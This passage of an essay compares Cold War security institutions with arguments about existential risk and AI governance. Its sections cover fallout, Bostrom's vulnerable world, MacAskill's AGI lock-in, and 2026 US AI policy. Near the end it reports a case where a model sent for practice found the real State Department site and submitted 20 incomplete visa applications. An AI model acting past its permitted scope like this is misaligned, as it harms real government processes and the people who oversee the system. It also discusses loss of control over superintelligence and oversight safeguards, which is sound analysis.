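The radiation researchers Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land estimated in 2006 that external radiation from fallout would eventually cause about 22,000 cancers in the United States alone, half of them fatal. In a working paper, the economist Keith Meyers compared death rates in counties that received more and less fallout and estimated that it caused 340,000 to 690,000 deaths between 1951 and 1973, at least thirty times as many deaths as the 2006 estimate. For doses this small to kill so many people so quickly, fallout would have to be far more dangerous than the studies of the Techa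 villagers suggest. Counties with heavy fallout may also have differed in other ways that Meyers could not fully correct for.

Even the higher worldwide estimates of deaths from testing are small next to the toll of a nuclear war. Russia Matters quotes an estimate that a full-scale war in 1983 could have killed roughly a hundred million people on the first day. If the tests had lowered the chance of such a war by 2.4 percentage points, they would have saved, on average, as many people as the physicians' commission thought they would kill. But this would justify atmospheric testing only if there had been no other way to test. The United States first contained a nuclear test underground in 1957, and after 1963 both superpowers developed new warheads with underground tests alone.

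### Which costs deterrence required

The security costs fall into three groups. Some come with any credible threat of retaliation. Others came from decisions about how to compete, which a government could have made differently and still deterred an attack. The rest did nothing to prevent a war, though officials used the threat of one to excuse or hide them.

| Area | Required by deterrence | Chosen in the rivalry | Abuses under its cover |
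|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A force that can survive an attack and strike back | Tens of thousands of warheads, and several on each missile | – |
| Command | Someone with authority to order retaliation | One person's power to strike first, and plans to launch on warning | Telling voters in 1964 that only the president could order an attack |
| Secrecy | Codes, submarine positions, key parts of warhead designs | Making a whole field secret from birth | Hiding radiation experiments from the patients |
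| Counterespionage | Screening and watching people in sensitive jobs | Loyalty tests for all federal employees | COINTELPRO and the campaign against King |
| Production and testing | Plutonium and some tests | Atmospheric tests after underground ones became possible | Leaving the Techa villagers without warnings or wells |

Most of the money went to weapons, and deterrence probably required only part of that spending. In the 1960s McNamara's analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of its industry. Doubling the number would have added little, because the large cities would already have been destroyed. The United States needed more than 400, since some would be lost in a Soviet attack or fail on the way, but a stockpile of over 31,000 is hard to explain by retaliation alone.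 Most of the rest came from plans to destroy Soviet forces, rivalry among the armed services and a desire to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

It is harder to judge whether conventional forces were worth their cost, since cutting the troops in Germany might have saved money but left the Western allies more reliant on nuclear weapons.

### A break-even calculation

A small calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let S0 be the chance of avoiding nuclear war without the security institutions and S1 the chance with them. Count a free and peaceful world as worth 1 and the world after a nuclear war as worth v. If peace holds, the institutions still remove a share c of its value, through taxes, lost liberties and everything else. The expected values are then:

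- without the institutions: S0 + (1 − S0)v
- with the institutions: S1(1 − c) + (1 − S1)v

The two are equal when c has the value

c* = (S1 − S0)(1 − v) / S1

This is the break-even cost. Institutions that remove a larger share than this are not worth having, even if they work as promised.

Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war was 1 percent without the institutions and 0.5 percent with them. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 45 years is then 0.99^45, or 0.636, without them (S0) and 0.995^45, or 0.798, with them (S1). If nuclear war leaves nothing of value, the institutions are worth having as long as they remove less than about 20 percent of the value of peace. If the world after a war would still be worth half as much as a free and peaceful one, the limit falls to about 10 percent.

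| Annual risk without | Annual risk with | S0 | S1 | Break-even cost, v = 0 | Break-even cost, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.099 | 0.320 | 69% | 34% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.636 | 0.798 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.956 | 0.978 | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The institutions halve the risk in every row, but the cost they can justify differs by a factor of about thirty. The argument between Mueller and the people who fear near misses therefore matters a great deal. If the risk was only 0.1 percent a year to begin with, spending on nuclear weapons alone might have reached the most that halving it could justify.

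If the risk was near 1 percent and the institutions halved it, the American ones were probably worth having. Most Americans paid higher taxes, knew less about their government than they should have, and otherwise lived much as they would have without these institutions. It would be hard to put that loss at even a tenth of the value of a peaceful life. But both conditions are assumptions, and there is less evidence that the institutions halved the risk than that the risk was near 1 percent.

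Applying the calculation to all the institutions at once can also mislead. Submarines that lowered the risk of war could justify a large total cost, and COINTELPRO would then seem justified as part of that total. Assessing each program separately avoids this, because a program that did nothing to prevent war leaves S1 equal to S0, so its break-even cost is zero.

### If the institutions add risk, or never go away

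Some of the institutions also created dangers. Warning systems can give false alarms, and forces on high alert can have accidents. Secrecy kept the Americans from knowing what B-59 carried. It also hid the episode afterward, because the submarine commanders left it out of their report to their superiors in Moscow. Van Buuren argues that secrecy of this kind keeps people from learning from past accidents. She also mentions reports that the American government threatened North Vietnam with nuclear weapons thirteen times, although most Americans had turned against the war. Those threats were not meant to prevent a Soviet attack on the United States.

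Suppose the 1 percent annual risk consists of 0.8 percent for deliberate attack and 0.2 percent for accidents. Suppose also that the institutions cut the risk of attack to 0.3 percent but raise the risk of accidents to 0.6 percent by keeping more weapons ready to fire. The total is then 0.9 percent, and the break-even cost drops from 20 percent to about 4 percent if v is zero. If the risk of accidents rises to 0.9 percent instead, the total becomes 1.2 percent and the break-even cost is negative, which means the institutions would not be worth having even if they cost nothing and took away nobody's freedom.

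This gives governments a reason to spend money on making an institution safer, for example with locks on warheads or submarines that can wait out an attack.

How long the security institutions last also matters. Suppose the value of a peaceful world is spread evenly over the next 450 years, and the danger lasts for the first 45. Institutions that take 20 percent of each year's value for those 45 years and then disappear remove only 2 percent of the total, well below the 20 percent limit. If they never disappear, they remove the full 20 percent and only just break even. A harsh measure that ends can therefore be better than a mild one that is permanent, although nobody in 1947 could promise that a harsh measure would end.

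If the risks of 1 and 0.5 percent instead continue for a century, the break-even cost rises from 20 to about 40 percent, because the total risk of war to prevent is greater. Russia and the United States still have thousands of warheads, so their warning systems and protected submarines may still be justified. The same can't be said for legal powers that remain mainly because nobody repealed them.

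### People who never agreed

The calculation adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person, but a higher chance of peace for a family in Chicago does not compensate a Marshall Islander with cancer. Some people lost their homes or their health so that others would be safer, and most of them never agreed to it.

In February 1946 an American commodore, Ben Wyatt, asked the 167 people of Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, to leave their atoll "for the good of mankind" so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. The islanders agreed, but Washington had already chosen the site, so they had little choice. On March 1, 1954, a hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers expected and covered the atoll of Rongelap in fallout. American forces took about two days to evacuate its people. Van Buuren writes that secrecy made it easier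 to expose thousands of civilians to harmful radiation during the French tests in Polynesia.

A defender of the tests could answer that governments routinely impose risks on people without their consent, for example by building roads, and that a nuclear war might have killed the people living near the test sites too. Someone who did not know where they would be born might accept a small risk of cancer in return for a lower risk of war. That is a fair reply where the risks are small, widely shared and known. But governments put the worst of the fallout on people with little political power, such as islanders under American or French rule and Kazakh herders near the Soviet test site, and told them little about the danger.

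Even someone who thinks that preventing nuclear war can override individual rights should expect more from these governments. If survival required a test, officials could still have chosen the least harmful way to do it, warned the people nearby and paid promptly for the damage. None of these steps would have weakened deterrence. The United States began testing in Nevada in 1951, but Congress did not create a compensation program for people living downwind until 1990, when it offered them $50,000 each. People who lived near the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, could not apply until Congress extended the program in July 2025.

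## How writers on existential risk took up the problem, 2008 to 2026

Some victims of Cold War security measures eventually received compensation, or at least an admission of what officials had done. This was possible because governments changed and people could pressure them. Since 2008, writers on existential risk have asked whether a future government could make such corrections impossible. If it could, a political sacrifice made to prevent a catastrophe might be permanent.

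### Caplan on lasting tyranny

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. Military defeat destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the successors of Stalin and Mao were less willing to go on killing. Caplan argues that poverty doesn't explain the change, because both dictators were secure in power while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

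He thinks the successors softened largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials were the most likely to travel abroad, where they could see that others lived better, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by closing its borders, as North Korea did, but it would then fall behind its rivals in technology and weapons.

A world government would not face this dilemma, since it would have no rivals or richer neighbors. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, perhaps out of trading blocs or an environmental agency with real powers. If it later became totalitarian, its officials would have no free country left to show them an alternative. He fears that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes could persuade people to create a world government.

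Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of countries never decreases and 25 percent if it drops to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20 percent chance, since anything higher would push the total above 5 percent. He admits that his estimates involve guesswork. But if a world state did carry a one-in-four risk of losing everything of value, the break-even calculation implies that this risk would not be worth accepting to halve a 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war over 45 years. Caplan adds that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

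He concedes that a small risk of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. He also concedes that his evidence is thin, because the communist governments of the Soviet bloc fell together and count as roughly one case. The American record partly contradicts his warning that belief in a grave danger, and in the need for great sacrifices, leads toward totalitarianism. Many Americans held both beliefs in 1950, yet the country kept its elections and courts. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained that people who study catastrophes have a libertarian bias. He agreed that government carries risks but argued that anarchy does too.

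### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford and one of the book's editors, made the best-known case on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

In his main thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If Leo Szilard had discovered the easy method, he could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could close physics departments, but some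 of the expelled students would work out the reason. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for owning forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because in the other one society collapses into nuclear civil wars.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent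 of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the glass and metal bomb.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating, such as launching a nuclear first strike that would succeed.
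- Type 2b: very many people gain from small harmful acts that add up to a disaster, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and even careful, well-coordinated people use it because they have misjudged it.

He considers milder remedies first. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe, and another laboratory can discover what one keeps secret. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction helps little if one person is enough to cause it. He estimates that halving their number would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

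Two remedies remain. For Type 1 dangers, the police would have to intercept almost every attempt before it succeeded. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software watches for suspicious behavior and alerts human officers. He suggests this might soon cost about $140 per person a year. For Type 2a dangers, a global institution or one dominant state would need the power to restrain every government. Type 1 dangers would also require global governance if some states refused to watch their citizens closely enough.

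The Cold War nuclear danger was mostly of Type 2a, and Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance helps with that type. He notes that strong states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda made past wars bloodier. His argument therefore supports the 1946 attempt at international control but not programs such as COINTELPRO. States failed for decades to agree on deep disarmament, even though everyone knew the danger was real, so he thinks it would be rash to rely on them to cooperate quickly when a new danger appears.

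Building a surveillance system takes years, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a bad ruler to use. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve its use. He also thinks a system built calmly might be safer than one built in panic.

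He doesn't conclude that governments should do any of this. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He calls the reasons it gives for surveillance and global governance *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations may outweigh them. He mentions despotism, conformity and the capture of a world government among them, and leaves the weighing to others. For the near term he recommends narrower steps, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

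Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, replied to an early version of Bostrom's argument. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to something like easy nuclear weapons, and warned against relying too much on governance. The FBI's record also suggests that policing would be hard to limit to the acts Bostrom's argument covers, which nearly everyone condemns. FBI programs that began by looking for Soviet agents went on to target civil rights leaders. Bostrom also expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The agency that chose whom to jail would have great power over everyone else.

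### Who speaks for humanity

Bostrom describes what might be necessary without saying how politicians would justify it. The political scientist Nathan Sears addressed that question in a 2020 article on "existential security". As Hobson and Corry describe it, Sears compared national security, which protects states, with human security, which protects individuals, and proposed a third framework to protect humanity from extinction. He adopted the Copenhagen School's idea that a threat to survival can justify exceptional measures, and he thought security follows the same logic whatever it protects.

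Hobson and Corry doubt this, because the modern idea of security took shape in particular circumstances. From around 1940 governments replaced ministries of war with institutions of "national security", and during the Cold War people came to use the term in a way that divided the world into "us" and "them". Applying it to humanity might carry over that division. No one is officially entitled to speak for humanity, so powerful states would probably do it, as the United States did at Bikini.

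They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an enemy's missiles, leads fairly directly to harm, while a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later. Measures against risks can therefore spread widely and have no obvious end. American officials could count Soviet missiles, but nobody can show that a technology that doesn't exist yet would be harmless. The FBI's pursuit of "subversion" was similarly open-ended.

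In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticize the ethical theory behind much of this work. Many writers on existential risk give moral weight to an enormous number of possible future people. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion lives. With stakes this large, almost any measure can appear justified, including dangerous ones. They also object that only a small, unrepresentative group holds these values, while the policies would affect everyone.

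Their worry about misuse is reasonable, but the same arithmetic can be used against emergency powers. If the future is that valuable, a tiny increase in the chance of permanent tyranny is also extremely bad. The calculation justifies surveillance only when people count the lives lost to extinction and leave out what a lasting tyranny would destroy.

Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies through bans and moratoriums than watch everyone, and they would have citizens deliberate about which risks to accept. They cite the 1976 convention against using weather control and other environmental modification as weapons, which seems to have discouraged further research. That is a weak precedent for a technology that could decide a war. Governments failed to agree to ban the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty against biological weapons.

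Attempts to make humanity the thing to protect can also fail outright, as they did with the bomb in the 1940s. American officials instead built the Cold War state in the name of national security, so its abuses aren't evidence that appeals to humanity are more dangerous than appeals to the nation.

### MacAskill and lock-in

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth of six essays in Forethought's "Better Futures" series, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people can lastingly influence both whether anyone survives and how good the future is if they do. He is answering the objection that only preventing extinction matters in the very long run, because the effects of all other actions eventually "wash out".

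MacAskill, following Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. The feature need not stay fixed. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but some futures would have become much less likely. He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control.

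MacAskill's main mechanism uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A dominant government could write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AGI authority over the military and police, whose robots would also have to obey the constitution. Copies stored in several places would protect the AGI from destruction. As the working versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to judges.

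Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies. But every copy would share his ambition and suspicion, so they might well turn on each other. Rulers might even design citizens who wanted to obey, which would make terror and surveillance unnecessary.

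With no outside rivals, such a regime would not have to fear conquest or comparison. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into overwhelming power. In 2008, at Bostrom's suggestion, Caplan had considered a similar route to world domination, but he dismissed it because he thought modern communications would end any monopoly too soon. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and did not lead to world government, which fits Caplan's view. But MacAskill's argument depends on AI speeding up its own improvement, which atomic bombs could not do.

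A ruler would not need all these technologies at the start. A ruler whose power was secure for ten years could use that time to make it secure for twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Unlike Higgs's ratchet, this process would not need a new crisis for each step.

These technologies would weaken most of what ended or softened Cold War arrangements:

| What brought change | Cold War example | What could block it |
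|---|---|---|
| Death | After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released many prisoners | Rulers who live indefinitely or copy themselves |
| Defection | KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament during the 1991 coup | Soldiers and police replaced by machines that obey |
| Elections | Richard Nixon promised in 1968 to end the draft, and it ended in 1973 | A constitution that voters can't amend, enforced by AGI |
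| Competition | Soviet officials saw that Western countries were richer | One dominant power, or no free country left |

Nobody has built any of the mechanisms in the right-hand column. The AGI constitution also depends on engineers being able to give an AI a precise goal and confirm that the AI keeps it. If they can't, a ruler who handed the army to AGI might lose control of it.

### Can later generations repair the damage?

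People who put survival first usually reason that extinction is final, while a surviving society can recover lost freedoms. The Cold War offers good evidence of such recovery. The FBI ended COINTELPRO, and Communist rule in the Soviet Union ended after 74 years, though this did not help the people it had killed. *Stable totalitarianism* ranks lasting tyranny somewhat below the most urgent problems because it would take several unlikely steps, with a regime first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself.

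MacAskill answers that extinction may be less final than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. This is very speculative, since human-like intelligence has evolved only once that we know of. His better reply is that many people who put survival first also want to prevent AI from seizing power, even though such an AI would probably build a civilization of its own. To call that outcome worse, they have to judge how good different futures would be, so they can't dismiss other work on the quality of the future by saying that such judgments are impossible.

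Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the conditions that allowed repair after the Cold War would still exist. A surveillance law with an end date, in a country with elections and free neighbors, leaves those conditions in place, so putting survival first is reasonable there. A world government with no rivals would have no free neighbors, and AGI enforcement might remove the remaining conditions. The Cold War record can't show that such losses could be repaired.

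The hardest case is a Type 1 danger that only worldwide policing could stop. Caplan would first want strong evidence that the danger was real, since few problems of the last century turned out to be as intolerable as people thought. Bostrom replies that convincing evidence might arrive too late to build the protection.

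## Security institutions for advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments have taken some steps against the dangers of advanced AI without waiting for conclusive evidence, but most are modest and easy to reverse, and institutions on the scale of the Cold War state exist only as proposals. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about plans to train any model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share their safety findings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that even while the order was in force, companies never had to run any particular test.

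### A Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance over countries without it. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress has not created the program.

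Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the government has put all American AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. The president might be able to do much of this without a new law, because the Defense Production Act lets him allocate scarce goods and facilities and make companies accept defense contracts. If the project took up most of the available computing power, other companies could not train rival models. Whether the Act gives him that much power is disputed.

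She proposes seven safeguards:

- Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
- Both staff and leaders can halt the work, and each new stage needs a positive case that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can block the training of a new model.
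- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- Planners prepare for stolen models, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.
- A research group develops ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board limits how much research AI systems may do on their own.

Her proposal for urgent warnings borrows from CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the president faster. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants staff to be able to dissent anonymously through a representative. A channel like that might have helped the Manhattan Project scientists who thought General Groves was wrong to expect a twenty-year American monopoly.

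### Would winning the race protect democracy?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Good security could stop the rival from keeping pace through spying, but that would give it more reason to attack. Losing control of a system that could defeat armies would also be catastrophic, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control one.

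Their third argument is that a system that let the United States dominate other countries would also let whoever controlled it dominate the United States, whether that was a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. A coup usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders, but a superintelligence might obey such orders unless its designers had built it to refuse. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the checks and balances of the US Constitution. Katzke and Futerman doubt that these could restrain so much power, especially if a hurried and secret project had created it.

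The danger to democracy depends on AI giving someone a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually and several countries keep up, nobody gains that much power, at home or abroad. But that would also weaken the case for racing, so supporters of the race can't easily dismiss the danger as far-fetched.

Supporters of a state project can reply that private control is worse. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, Congress can refuse to fund a project, and the Constitution limits what officials may do. This is a good argument against letting one company control superintelligence, but it depends on Congress knowing what it is paying for, and officials told only seven members about the atomic bomb. A single state project would also put the developer, the regulator and the army under the same president. Private developers can at least refuse the government or sue it. Hastings-Woodhouse's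 board would restore some of that separation if the president could not overrule it or replace its members at will.

Katzke and Futerman would prefer a verified agreement with China not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be better than even. The trust an agreement needs therefore depends on how bad winning would be, and the danger to the winner's democracy is a large part of that.

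### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out another approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. It works like this:

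1. A country that built superintelligence first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop it.
2. They already have ways to do so, such as cyberattacks on the project's data centers. If those failed, they could bomb the buildings.
3. Each government expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, so it doesn't make one.

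Hendrycks and his co-authors say that they are analyzing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks.

Wohlstetter argued that nuclear deterrence required weapons that could survive an attack, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while AI projects remain vulnerable to one. Governments also have to know how far along their rivals are, which takes spies or inspectors. A secret, heavily guarded Manhattan Project for AI would undermine both conditions, so the United States could not sensibly pursue it and MAIM at the same time.

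*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence would at least slow both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up. But deterrence would probably only delay AI progress, and it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Companies train very large models for ordinary business, and a government that mistook one of these training runs for such a bid could start a war.

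### Classifying AI research

A government could also classify AI research to try to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, much as Congress did with nuclear Restricted Data in 1946. Mark and Scher think a court would presume such a ban on publishing unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be difficult for a paper on training methods, because someone would still need a great deal of computing power and further work to cause harm with it.

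The closest precedent they discuss is from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, an academic, needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed with him that the license requirement restricted his speech. The appeals court did not extend the protection to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the Supreme Court never heard the case.

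Mark and Scher conclude from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of a finished model much more easily than it could censor research. Restricting releases would also do less harm to science. The case of the gas centrifuge suggests that guarding particular designs can be worthwhile. Congress would probably still have to pass a law, and Mark and Scher worry that federal agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

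Pressure for secrecy is likely to grow. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not say a foreign government was behind it.

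### What Washington has set up

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to create internal teams to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

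Officials and the companies met on December 3 to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Because the companies choose and pay their own auditors, much will depend on whether anyone publishes the auditors' findings.

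Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An intelligence chief is an unusual choice to deal with domestic companies. Clayton has cited as models the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, both civilian regulators whose powers come from Congress.

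The force faced its first test within days, when Anthropic reported in October that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website. The force replied that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that don't comply, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

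The status of this reporting duty is unclear. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents. About a week after the task force had declared reporting mandatory, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described the task force as still considering whether to require it.

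The Justice Department has since created a task force of its own, which includes the FBI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and advise on legislation. Like Clayton's group, it mostly brings together people who already work for the government.

### Chips, cyber tools and a channel to Beijing

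Export controls are the oldest and firmest of the existing measures. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In November the department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centers abroad, and House leaders of both parties supported putting tighter controls in the annual defense bill.

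A government that believed survival depended on keeping these chips from China would hardly have approved such large sales. The controls do have one political advantage over classification, since they limit equipment sales and leave scientists free to publish.

Companies also restrict some of their own products. OpenAI, for example, limits who can use its models' most advanced hacking abilities. This resembles a security clearance, except that OpenAI decides who gets one.

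Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would cover ways to test advanced models, human control of AI, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The channel would resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

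After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The unwritten promise is better than none, but neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

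### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest conflict so far between the government and an AI company concerns surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the company's account of what followed. In September 2025, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute became public in February 2026, and on March 4 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

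Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military work the Pentagon considered authorized. It did not question the company's good intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge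 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy it.

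Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

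The government has a serious argument that in a democracy, elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a commander can't depend on software that might refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by buying a different model. The designation went further by also restricting what other companies could use.

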